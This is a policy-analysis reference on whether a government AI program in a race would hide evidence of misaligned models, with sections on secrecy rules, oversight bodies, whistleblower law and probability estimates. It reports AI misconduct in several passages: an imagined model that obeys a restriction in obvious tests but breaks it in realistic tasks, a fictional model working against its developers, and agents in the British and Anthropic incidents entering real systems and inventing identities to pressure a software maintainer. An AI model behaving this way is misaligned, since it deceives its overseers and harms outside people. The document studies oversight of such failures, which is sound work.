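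Evidence of misalignment could become secret without anyone forging records or lying. The tester marks the report as the classification guide requires, and the manager limits access to people who need it for their work. At a public hearing, the head of the program properly declines to discuss the vulnerabilities of current models, and would give the same answer if the models had none.

This kind of fault makes true statements especially misleading. The program could accurately report that the model obeyed the restriction 499 times out of 500 in ordinary tests. Only someone who knew about the other 500 tasks would recognize that good result as evidence of the fault.

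A manager who wanted to hide the fault could cite a real security reason for classifying the page that lists the clues, because that page is both the most useful to an adversary and the best proof that the safeguards failed. The section 1.7 ban would therefore be little obstacle. Abuse would more likely occur afterward, for instance if the manager refused to prepare an unclassified summary or moved the whole report into a special access program when only the list of clues needed that protection.

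A program in a race has another motive to hide evidence of misalignment, because it depends on people who could stop funding it. Pistillo and Stix warn that if officials see a model as unreliable, decision makers will not adopt it and Congress will not fund it. They are arguing for more thorough testing, but a manager might instead respond by keeping bad results from Congress.

That manager's fear of losing money can't justify keeping the finding from cleared members of the responsible committees in Congress, even if the fear is sincere. The manager might believe that a budget cut would let a rival win the race, and so that bad news in Congress would threaten national security just as a leak would. Sandia's experts had a similar worry about nuclear accidents in 1959. But the order's test is whether *unauthorized* disclosure would do damage. Briefing these members is authorized, and deciding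 whether to cut the budget is part of their job.

### The case that a centralized project would hide failures

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the most direct prediction of concealment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. The post predicts that the leaders of the first AGI project will keep it secret for months because they fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up or an order to stop. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and choose which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak.

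The post describes a company working closely with the White House, so it fits a state AI program only if the government directs the work. Its claim about how many people would have access is plausible whether a company or the government is in charge, since special access programs exist to keep that number small. Its claim about motives depends more on history. According to the post, the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, and it succeeded, though it failed to hide from Soviet spies.

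The post concludes from this that publishing the arguments for a model's safety would do little harm, because China would probably learn what was happening anyway and could not use such arguments to go faster. This is persuasive for the general reasoning and the bare fact of a failure, but weaker for the clues and prompts in the imagined report, which criminals without a spy service could also use. The author once thought that openness would make the race worse and now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, but is not confident in any of this.

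A single project would also have fewer outsiders able to catch its failures. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing developers have the expertise and incentive to expose each other's malpractice, and that some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A government could write checks into a single project's rules, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The project might also be politically harder to slow down if it had been created to beat China.

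Forethought also acknowledges that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more money and government help to defend them, although it might attract more serious attacks. Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it calls the question very unclear.

Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit worried about AI-caused extinction, are more critical. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in a national project that is racing, though they count the project's central control over safeguards as an advantage. One of their open research questions is how the project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous. With the imagined finding, the answer depends on whether the report reaches someone able and willing to stop the program.

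Secrecy may also prevent anyone from checking the argument for continuing. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent, and that the need to beat Nazi Germany was used to justify their staying even though the German threat had largely faded. In a state AI program, a tester who wanted to pause the model might hear that a rival was only weeks behind. The intelligence behind that claim would probably be more secret than the test report, so the tester would have to take it on trust.

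In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario meant as a forecast, researchers at a company called OpenBrain find signs that their most advanced model is working against them, and they circulate a memo. The safety team wants to go back to an older model, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In October 2027 someone leaks the memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee of officials and company managers, which hears the same argument about the two-month lead.

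The story illustrates concealment without lies, because nobody in it destroys the memo or denies that it exists. But it is not evidence that events would go this way. The AI Futures Project also produced this scenario, so it adds no independent support to the post's prediction. The story also involves a private company, OpenBrain, while a leaker from a state program would face the criminal laws on classified information.

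### The case that state control would mean better reporting

Others see state control as a way to learn more about what AI labs do. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, complains that most people have "no visibility into the labs". Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the financial markets reject them, and to run their research somewhat like that of the national laboratories. They argue that Congress could supervise the work more rigorously than venture capitalists have, and that the models could become open and transparent.

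Public ownership would bring the laboratories' records under the Freedom of Information Act, but it would also let the government classify their test results. Schneier and Sanders have in mind a civilian service that gives up the race to AGI, and such a service would have fewer sound reasons for secrecy and less to fear from bad news. Their argument is much weaker for a government program created to beat China. At Sandia, a national laboratory, warnings about unsafe bombs stayed secret for about forty years.

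*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) makes a more detailed case, though it takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI. Under its proposal, technical teams would have to report at fixed intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share some test results, but not to run particular tests or report particular abilities. A government project could therefore impose stronger duties than American companies faced even under that order.

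Under this scheme, the imagined finding would go quickly to the project's board, designated officials, internal auditors and a separate risk team if the list covered models that behave differently when tested. Otherwise, it might wait for the next quarterly report. Secrecy need not slow this reporting. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a government system set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

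These two expectations are compatible, because a program could report failures to its leaders within the hour and still hide them from Congress for years. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes rules but doesn't predict that a government in a hurry would adopt them, while the AI Futures Project predicts what leaders would do without such rules.

### Classifying AI research by law

Mark and Scher examine secrecy that would also cover work outside the government. Congress could pass a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act that let agencies classify AI research at universities and companies. Researchers could then publish their findings only after the government declassified them. The aim would be to keep dangerous methods from rival states and malicious groups, and Mark and Scher consider the policy sound in principle.

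Such a law could also remove a useful check on a state AI program. If a university team found the same fault in a commercial model, its paper would warn the program's users while the program's own report stayed secret. The law might let an agency block the paper's publication. A careful statute could exempt findings of failure and restrict only methods for building more powerful models, but many papers contain both.

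Courts might block the scheme. Mark and Scher think judges would treat it as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, as it had to in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher suggest that its defence may depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI is such a threat. That argument would be awkward for a program that had been assuring Congress that its models were under control.

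## What brings hidden failures out, and which checks could be built in?

In January 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission faced two serious nuclear accidents. On January 3 one of three men working on SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central control rod out much too far by hand, and the reactor exploded, killing all three. On January 24 two hydrogen bombs fell at Goldsboro. The commission announced the reactor accident almost at once, and within months Congress published the investigators' report, which disclosed that the control rods had been sticking before the explosion. The near miss at Goldsboro stayed secret for 52 years.

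The difference arose partly because reactors were less secret than bombs, not because of the commission's general attitude to secrecy. The SL-1 accident was also harder to hide, because it left three bodies and a building so radioactive that rescuers could stay in it for only a minute or so. At Goldsboro the public could see a crashed plane, but the evidence that a bomb had nearly exploded was inside a switch that only a weapons laboratory could examine.

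Visible damage may expose only part of a failure. In January 1966, four hydrogen bombs fell from a B-52 after it collided with a tanker plane over the Spanish village of Palomares, and two of them scattered plutonium over farmland. The United States admitted within days that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, but it didn't confirm that one was missing until early March, although reporters had watched the Navy search the sea for weeks. Officials had a fair reason to keep quiet, since the Soviet Union might have looked for the bomb too. After recovering it in April, the Navy let journalists photograph it, partly to prove that the search had succeeded.

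A failure that damages nothing usually becomes public only through a leak. In August 2007, airmen at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. The crew flew them to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed. Military Times reported the flight a week later, citing unnamed officers. The Air Force then set aside its policy of never confirming where nuclear weapons are, and it published its main findings in October. In a similar case this year, Brumfiel (2026) revealed in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the Energy Department had overhauled its reactor safety directives and shown them to the companies it regulates but not to the public. The department published them a month later.

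Congress can also require disclosure in advance. In 1983 it created an independent office in the Pentagon to judge whether new weapons work, and required the director to report every year. For decades the office published an unclassified version that named the weapons and described their faults, even though enemies could read it. The Pentagon ended the public reports in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon said that cutting the office would save money, and critics warned of costly mistakes.

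A model that deceives its testers leaves no visible physical damage. Unless it attacks somebody outside the program, as OpenAI's models did in July, the failure would be more like the Minot flight than SL-1, and the public would depend on a leaker, a reporting law or an investigator with the right to inspect the program to learn of it.

### Inspectors general and the committees

Inspectors general can demand files and interview staff, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The Secretary of Defense may stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect intelligence or military plans, but Congress must be told within 30 days.

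Inspectors general have found serious failures in very secret programs. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, completed a Top Secret review of the agency's detention of terrorism suspects and reported that some interrogators had used unauthorized methods. The public could not read most of the review until August 2009, five years later, after a lawsuit.

The office is also easy to weaken. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. On that reasoning, the law protects an inspector general from dismissal for about a month. *Key oversight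 and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Senate confirmed a group of oversight officials, several of whom would lead agencies that the administration had downsized or otherwise weakened.

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate can look into programs that most legislators never hear of. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. But most committee members learned of the CIA's interrogation methods for detainees in September 2006, four years after the agency began using them. The Senate committee's full investigation followed a newspaper's disclosure in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff reviewed some six million pages, and CIA employees improperly searched the computers the staff were using. The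 committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report is still secret.

So the committee could establish in great detail what had happened once it knew where to look, but it needed a leak to start. Either committee can also begin a procedure to publish classified information over the president's objection. The House committee used its version in 2018 to release a memo about FBI surveillance, but the president wanted that memo published, so the release did little to test whether the procedure works when a president objects.

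### Staff who report a failure

A tester with a clearance can't lawfully take a classified finding to a newspaper. Since 1998, intelligence employees and contractors have been able to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

The procedure failed in 2019 over a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not forward it to the committees. The inspector general told them that a complaint existed, and they obtained it after the dispute became public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

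The 1998 whistleblower law might not protect a tester in a state AI program. It covers intelligence activities, which a program run by the Energy Department might not be. It also excludes differences of opinion about policy, and a manager could describe a dispute over whether to keep using a faulty model as one. Later rules forbid retaliation, including revoking a security clearance, but courts are very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions, and a tester who loses a clearance can no longer do the job.

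The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would bar AI companies from punishing staff who report serious dangers or security flaws to the government. The bill is written for private employers, so a contractor's employees in a state program might benefit, but civil servants and soldiers would probably still depend on the older laws.

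Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing rules for contractors require evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", and 40 broken restrictions in a test would hardly meet that standard. The proposal also includes a dissent channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for the person who complained. Managers would spend time on some complaints that turn out to be wrong. Anonymity would also be hard to protect in a special access program with 60 readers, because a complaint about one test would narrow the possible sources to the four or five people who ran it.

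### Reviewing the secrecy itself

The interagency appeals panel, ISCAP, overrules agencies often enough that requesters trust it, and the resulting appeals have helped overwhelm it. The figures below come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Appeals waiting at year's end |
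|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 1,286 |

The panel would have needed more than 50 years to clear its backlog at the 2019 rate, even with no new appeals. Its staff asked requesters whether they still wanted a decision, and none withdrew. In August 2026, over 1,200 appeals were still pending.

That month ISOO, whose director serves as the panel's executive secretary, issued new procedures. The panel will look for cases in which one ruling can settle many appeals. It will also consider sending appeals back to agencies that never decided them. More than half of the docket comes from missed deadlines, so this could sharply reduce the backlog on paper. But the appeals would return to agencies that have already missed either the one-year limit for answering a request or the 180-day limit for answering an internal appeal. ISOO promises to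 track them.

The most useful change for an AI program is that ISOO now says agencies must write the panel's precedents into their classification guides, and its staff will ask them to confirm that they have. In 2017 a writer for Unredacted, who had waited six years for rulings on two Navy appeals, complained that the panel's decisions seemed to have little effect on what agencies did next, since the executive order only requires them to "consider" those decisions. With precedents in the guides, a single ruling that the bare fact of a failed safety test is not secret could change how agencies mark thousands of later reports, but someone would have to win that ruling first. The panel gives priority to appeals from people inside the system, though it receives very few.

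The Public Interest Declassification Board can take up a subject without waiting for an appeal. The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint four. Congress can ask it to review particular records or to judge whether their classification is proper, and in 2025 the board's outreach to legislators led to requests from both chambers. A committee that suspected an AI program of hiding test results could use this route. However, the board can only make recommendations to the president, who makes the decision. It relies on staff from the Information Security Oversight Office, has asked for stable funding of its own, and could not meet in October or November 2025 because of the government shutdown.

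### The nuclear safety board

All these bodies deal with secrecy or misconduct in general. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is closer to what an AI program would need, because its engineers check the technical safety of ongoing secret work.

Congress created the Board in September 1988. The Energy Department's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) says legislators were worried about how well the department protected workers and the public at its weapons plants. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* reports that they had begun investigating after press reports of contaminated soil and water. The list of thirty incidents at Savannah River reached the Senate at the very end of that month, too late to have prompted the Board's creation.

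The Board is supposed to have five members, and the law caps its staff at 130. It can investigate accidents, examine designs and review safety standards, but it can't fine anyone or shut anything down. Its main tool is the formal recommendation. The Secretary of Energy must accept or reject each one in writing and publish the reasons, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020). The Board can also issue a binding demand for a report on a particular problem.

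Much of this happens in public. The Board has resident inspectors at five sites, including Los Alamos and the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. It publishes their observations every week in its *Resident Inspector Weekly Report*. In October 2025 it sent the department the results of an investigation into workers' allegations about parts that keep weapons safe during assembly, which had found 19 ways to improve safety, and it released a public version. If the government can publish that about nuclear weapons, a comparable summary about an AI model seems possible too. It would need more care, because a reader can't build a bomb part from an inspector's note, but a careless note on a model might include a prompt that defeats it.

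Publishing a recommendation doesn't guarantee that the department follows it. The department rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium plant at Savannah River. The Board responded by demanding yearly reports on the safety work there, and the one due in April 2026 did not arrive.

In May 2018 the department tried to narrow the Board's access by replacing a manual, whose first version the two agencies had written together, with Order 140.1, which it wrote alone. The deputy secretary, Dan Brouillette, argued that the manual was outdated and had blurred the line between the department's responsibility for safety and the Board's advisory role. Under the order, contractors needed permission to deal with the Board's staff, and the Board could not see anything the department called "predecisional", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 33*.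 ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reported that the order could also have removed 71% of the buildings from the Board's jurisdiction because they posed no risk to people outside the fence. Half of the Board's technical reports were about workers inside the fence.

The Board objected at public hearings, and in December 2019 Congress amended the law to protect workers explicitly and to limit the grounds on which the secretary could refuse access. GAO later found that the order had contained restrictions with no basis even in the original law. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the department and the Board signed an agreement on access.

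The same act of Congress that produced this apparent success for oversight also stopped most Board members from serving past the end of their terms, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The Board has lacked the three members it needs for a quorum since January 2025, and has had only one member since October 2025. Without a quorum, it can't issue formal recommendations for the secretary to answer, even though its authority to issue them hasn't been repealed.

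The department then began to withhold information again. The Board reported no refusals for the first half of 2025 and only delays for the second. In July 2026, it reported to Congress eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). It had asked for 33 documents but had been unable to review the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous.

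The department gave its reasons in a memo of March 10, 2026, which the Board attached to a letter to the secretary (DNFSB, 2026). It told field offices not to share draft standards or internal deliberations, and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. Some of this is reasonable, since the Board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings and officials discuss options more freely if an outside agency isn't listening. But the law gives the Board access to what *the Board* considers necessary, and Congress confirmed in 2019 that this includes deliberations. The department also cited a clause that keeps the safety of atomic weapons out of the Board's functions, but left out the next sentence, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its work.

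By the Board's account, officials justified the eight refusals by calling the material internal, predecisional or outside the Board's mission. They never claimed it was too secret for the Board's staff, so neither the section 1.7 ban nor a perfect classification guide would help here. The dispute was still open in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

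The Board lacks a quorum but has kept one power, which is to tell people what it isn't allowed to see. Its public April report on the Nevada test site recorded the department's "recent trend" of denying access. By law, Congress also receives a list of refusals every six months. An AI program's overseers would need at least the power to report refusals, since a legislator who reads "access denied to test logs" would know to ask about those logs.

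### Rules to write before the first failure

The best argument for writing disclosure rules before a failure happens is that officials mostly don't yet know who will look bad, whereas those deciding what to disclose afterward do. Four kinds of rule would cover most disclosure decisions.

The program's classification guide could state that the fact of a safety failure and its severity are unclassified, while methods, prompts and users' names stay secret. The main drawback is that an adversary would learn when the program has a known weakness. A series of severity ratings would also show a rival roughly how reliable the models were becoming.

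Severity needs a written scale, or managers will argue every rating down. In the earlier imagined finding, the model broke a restriction in 40 of 500 realistic tasks and in one of 500 obvious tests. If the scale calls any rate above 5% "serious", the 8% rate on realistic tasks is serious, but the pooled rate of 41 in 1,000, or 4.1%, is not. Both figures are correct, so the guide would have to specify in advance that the worse set of tasks decides the rating, and someone other than the model's managers would have to apply it.

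People learn little from a rating alone, so a second rule could require an unclassified summary within, say, 30 days. If the program is still fixing a dangerous fault, the summary could wait until the day of the repair, but that delay should have a limit, perhaps 90 days, because a program can be "still fixing" something indefinitely. Writing the summary takes time from the people who understand the fault best, who are also repairing it. A tester might also help an attacker by including a detail that looks harmless, such as what kind of email had misled the model. A second reviewer would catch some of these mistakes but add a few days.

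The third measure is to set release dates. The guide could require a full test report to be released when the last office stops using the model or after two years, whichever comes first. This would be far better than the default ten years. But models inherit faults, so publishing an old report could give away an attack that works on the next model. The department's head could therefore be allowed to keep particular passages secret for longer, with written notice to Congress each time. Officials would have to ask for each extension, though they would probably ask too often.

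Mandatory reports to overseers would matter most while a fault is still too dangerous to describe in detail to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the threshold for reporting an ability well below the level at which the program would have to stop. Company policies in 2025 suggest how often routine reports could be required. OpenAI's called for new tests with every doubling of effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms), Anthropic's with every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's with every sixfold increase. Under those rules, a 64-fold increase would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. More frequent tests catch problems earlier but take more staff time and computing power.

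Sending bad results straight to Congress adds a risk of leaks, and a tester who knows a result will go there may design a gentler test or not run it. Rules can make this less likely by specifying the tests as well as the reports. The program could also send each report to its managers and to a few cleared committee staff at the same time, so that no manager has to decide whether to pass on bad news.

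The nuclear board's experience suggests adding a penalty for failing to report. The Energy Department missed one binding deadline after another in 2026 and faced no consequences. Congress could bar an AI program from giving a model to any new office while a required report is overdue. That delay might be harmful in a race with a rival, so the president would need a way to waive the rule, and could send each waiver to the committees with the reasons for it.

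A president could put all four rules into an order within weeks, but the next president could remove them just as quickly. A statute would last longer. It could also avoid the nuclear board's worst weakness by letting members serve until someone replaces them and letting the remaining members use the board's full powers.

Congress would have to decide how much power to give such a board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block the training of new models. That board could stop a dangerous project, which the nuclear board cannot do. But if it approved a model that later failed, it would share the blame and might prefer not to publish the failure. The nuclear board has only ever given advice, so it loses nothing by reporting that the department ignored it. Congress could create two bodies, one to approve models and another to inspect them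 and publish the findings, but this would require a second set of experts with security clearances, and the field has few of them.

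## How likely is it that a state AI program would hide its failures?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast or survey on whether a state AI program would hide its failures. The closest forecasts concern whether the United States will have such a program and who would control it. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that the project would be government-led, meaning that the government would decide when to start and stop training and would acquire the finished model. If the project was government-led, they gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Under the same assumption about 2035, these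 figures together imply roughly a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control.

The workshop participants were very unsure of the 34% estimate, and their average range was 11% to 61%. On a similar question, the forecast on the site Metaculus was only 13%. The workshop participants thought the most likely arrangement was a consortium of laboratories, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. A consortium might find it harder to hide a failure, because staff from several companies would probably see the test results.

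*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners, most of whom had worked in government. Asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI with human-level ability in every field, 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical. Respondents also wrote that no process existed for turning such a warning into a decision. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, so the sample may lean towards those already worried about AI. The answers concern whether anyone would notice a danger and act on it, not whether officials would pass on what they had noticed, so an estimate of concealment has to rest on the history and the rules.

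### Four events

Suppose testers in an American state program, racing against a rival, find a serious fault in their newest model. It might be the imagined model that broke a restriction in 40 of 500 realistic tasks. The fault has harmed nobody outside the program. For the program to hide the finding from everyone outside, and to do so partly to avoid blame, four things have to happen:

- Officials classify the evidence.
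- Outside researchers do not learn within a year that it exists.
- Overseers hear of it more than 90 days after the program's managers do, or never.
- Avoiding blame is a substantial reason for that delay, meaning that the managers would otherwise have told the overseers sooner.

The probabilities below are this reference's own judgements, and each one assumes that the events before it have already happened.

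A state AI program would almost certainly (90% to 99%) classify a failure. Classification rules cover the vulnerabilities of government systems, the program's classification guide would probably already require it, and some of the details would warrant secrecy. The main exception would be a program whose guide left the bare fact of a failure unclassified and whose staff followed the guide.

If a state AI program got a bad test result, the chance that outside researchers would hear nothing about it for a year is perhaps 60% to 90%. A bad test result leaves no visible damage, and a special access program might limit the report to a few dozen readers. But people leak, as they did with the government's AI testing framework and the safety report that NIST held back, though the risk of prison would deter some testers from leaking a Secret report.

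Whether the program would hide a failure from its overseers is harder to predict, and a 30% to 70% chance seems fair. Most members of the intelligence committees learned of the CIA's interrogation methods four years late, and this year the Energy Department refused eight times in six months to give its own safety board information. Committees also tend to start asking questions after reading a news story, so they are more likely to learn of a failure late if researchers and reporters don't know about it. But a manager has a selfish reason to tell Congress early, because legislators who knew about a fault will share the responsibility if it later causes a disaster.

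The motive is the most uncertain of the four, at 25% to 75%. Fear of leaks is a weaker explanation for withholding a report from people who are cleared to read it, but delay has other ordinary causes, such as neglect, slow paperwork and a wish to fix the fault before announcing it. Aftergood (2011) argued that the principles behind American secrecy are too broad to give officials clear guidance, so bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy tend to shape their decisions. That is a reason to expect self-interest often, but self-interested officials may want to keep control of a policy rather than avoid blame.

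The estimate depends largely on whether fear of losing money counts as a motive for hiding failures. A manager who delays disclosure because Congress might cut the budget over the failure is protecting the agency from the consequences of its own mistake, which is close to avoiding blame. Counting that fear would put the estimate near the top of the range, while counting only personal embarrassment would put it near the bottom.

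| Event, given the ones above it | Low | Middle | High | Final result if only this figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials classify the evidence | 90% | 95% | 99% | 18% to 20% |
| Researchers do not learn of it within a year | 60% | 80% | 90% | 14% to 21% |
| Overseers are not told, or hear late | 30% | 50% | 70% | 11% to 27% |
| Avoiding blame is a substantial reason | 25% | 50% | 75% | 10% to 29% |
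| All four | 4% | 19% | 47% | |

The middle figures multiply to 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.19, or about one chance in five. The estimate for motive affects the result most, followed closely by the estimate for the overseers. The estimate for classification hardly affects it, because officials would almost certainly classify the evidence. The 4% and 47% figures are extremes, since each requires every judgement to be wrong in the same direction.

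The estimated chance that both researchers and overseers are left uninformed, for any reason, is 38%. This estimate is more useful for safety than the one that includes motive, because a committee can't act on a failure it hasn't heard about, whatever the managers intended. It is also easier to refine, because an investigator could use dated records to establish when a committee received a report, but might never learn why it arrived late.

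The 19% also leaves out some concealment. If the managers told Congress within a week but classified the finding to keep an embarrassing story out of the newspapers, the third event would not have happened, so the 19% would not include this case. The chance that fear of blame affects the program's secrecy at some point is therefore higher than 19%.

The 19% chance is for a single finding. A program that made five such findings would have a 65% chance of hiding at least one if each decision were independent. But the same managers would make all five decisions under the same guide, so they would probably handle later failures as they had handled the first. The chance of at least one hidden failure among the five is therefore between 19% and 65%.

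### Why history supplies no base rate

We can't estimate how often state programs hide their failures from the seven American weapons cases sorted earlier by motive, because those cases are disputes that became public, and nobody knows what share of all failures they represent. Officials recorded a motive of concealment in one case and critics inferred it in three more, but the resulting range of one in seven to four in seven applies only to these cases.

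An invented example shows how misleading such a collection can be. Suppose a weapons program has 100 serious failures, promptly tells its overseers about 60, and hides the other 40. Ten of the hidden failures eventually come out. Historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the reported failures, because promptly reported failures make less interesting stories. Two-thirds of the failures that readers know about were therefore hidden. If the program kept its secrets better, so that only 2 hidden failures came out, and historians wrote about 30 of the reported ones, the hidden share of known failures would fall to about 6%, even though the program hid 40% of its failures in both cases.

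The record omits successful concealment and most routine honesty, such as the Savannah River plant's daily and monthly reports. The first omission makes concealment look rarer than it is, the second makes it look more common, and nobody can say which effect is larger. A real base rate would require a complete list of one program's serious failures, including those still secret, with the date on which each overseer learned of each. Historians with clearances could compile that list for a closed program, but no such study seems to exist.

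One recent honest report comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving one of its systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise at the institute. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it.

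AISI published its account a week later and admitted its own part in the incident. It had deliberately left internet access open, had no live monitoring of the exercise, and had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the maintainer had already seen the code and AISI had to ask GitHub, the software host, to help remove what the agents left behind. Still, it could have said much less about its own mistakes, and a collection of scandals would leave out this case because AISI disclosed them.

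### What is different about AI

AI developers build their models by similar methods, so a fault in one may appear in others. By contrast, no outsider could have found the broken switch from Goldsboro by examining another country's bomb. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which the company's models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. One of the models involved, Mythos 5, also took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions in the British tests.

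If a state program hid a fault, a company or a university might find the same fault in its own models and publish it. The program's managers would then look worse for having kept quiet, which gives them a reason to report early. The risk of exposure is smaller if the program is far ahead of everyone else, because its models might have faults that weaker models don't show yet.

Anthropic also disclosed intrusions that it might have been able to hide, since the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them. This disclosure is better evidence of candour than disclosures that companies made when an outsider already had the facts, although the intrusions had left traces on other people's computers that someone might have found later. It is weaker evidence about whether a program would disclose a failure that never leaves its own machines.

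AI staff also come from a field in which people publish their results, change employers often and criticize their own companies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in August 2026 more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at the leading companies signed an open letter warning that AI might soon advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. People like that seem less likely than career weapons engineers to keep quiet about a dangerous model. But most of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project kept its secrets, though they too had come from universities where they published freely. A state program could also choose its staff partly for discretion, and people who wanted to publish might not apply.

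Two other differences make concealment more likely. The race gives officials more reason to hide bad news, since admitting that the model is unsafe might lead to a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects a government project to favour people whose safety assessments are less cautious, unless it has strong rules against this. If tests were inconclusive, its leaders might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake them. Such managers might keep a worrying result from Congress without thinking they were hiding anything, because they sincerely believed it was a false alarm.

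Few people outside the program could tell the people running it that they were wrong. The survey's respondents said the government lacked technical staff and could not check AI companies' statements for itself. That shortage would matter even more if the government were building the models, because most of the competent people would work for the program rather than its overseers.

Evidence of an AI failure is also open to interpretation. Engineers at Sandia could examine a switch and agree that it had moved to "armed", but in the British case AISI still could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. It later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*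 that it no longer believed the incidents were only operational issues. Anthropic was open about both judgements, but in a secret program a manager could report the milder one to Congress in good faith, and the committee might never see the transcripts that pointed to the other.

On balance, these differences probably make researchers more likely to learn of a fault, because they may discover it themselves, but probably don't make overseers more likely to hear of it promptly. The range for researchers therefore extends down to 60%, while the range for overseers is centred on 50%.

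### Different states, and failures that people can see

The 19% estimate applies to an American program in a race and a failure that harmed nobody outside the program. The table below gives estimates for other conditions. These are rougher than the earlier figures because there is less evidence for each.

| Situation | Classified | Researchers do not learn | Overseers late or not told | Blame a substantial reason | All four |
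|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American program in a race, failure not visible | 95% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| The same program, but the failure harms an outsider who notices | 90% | 15% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| American civilian program, no race, failure not visible | 70% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 6% |
| One-party state in a race, failure not visible | 98% | 95% | 70% | 60% | 39% |

Whether a program can hide a failure depends most on whether anyone outside it notices. If a model breaks into a company's servers and the company notices, the program can still classify its internal report, but it can't keep the attack itself secret for long. The two organisations that Anthropic reached would count as unaware victims, so if a state program had been responsible, its failure would have belonged in the top row until somebody told them.

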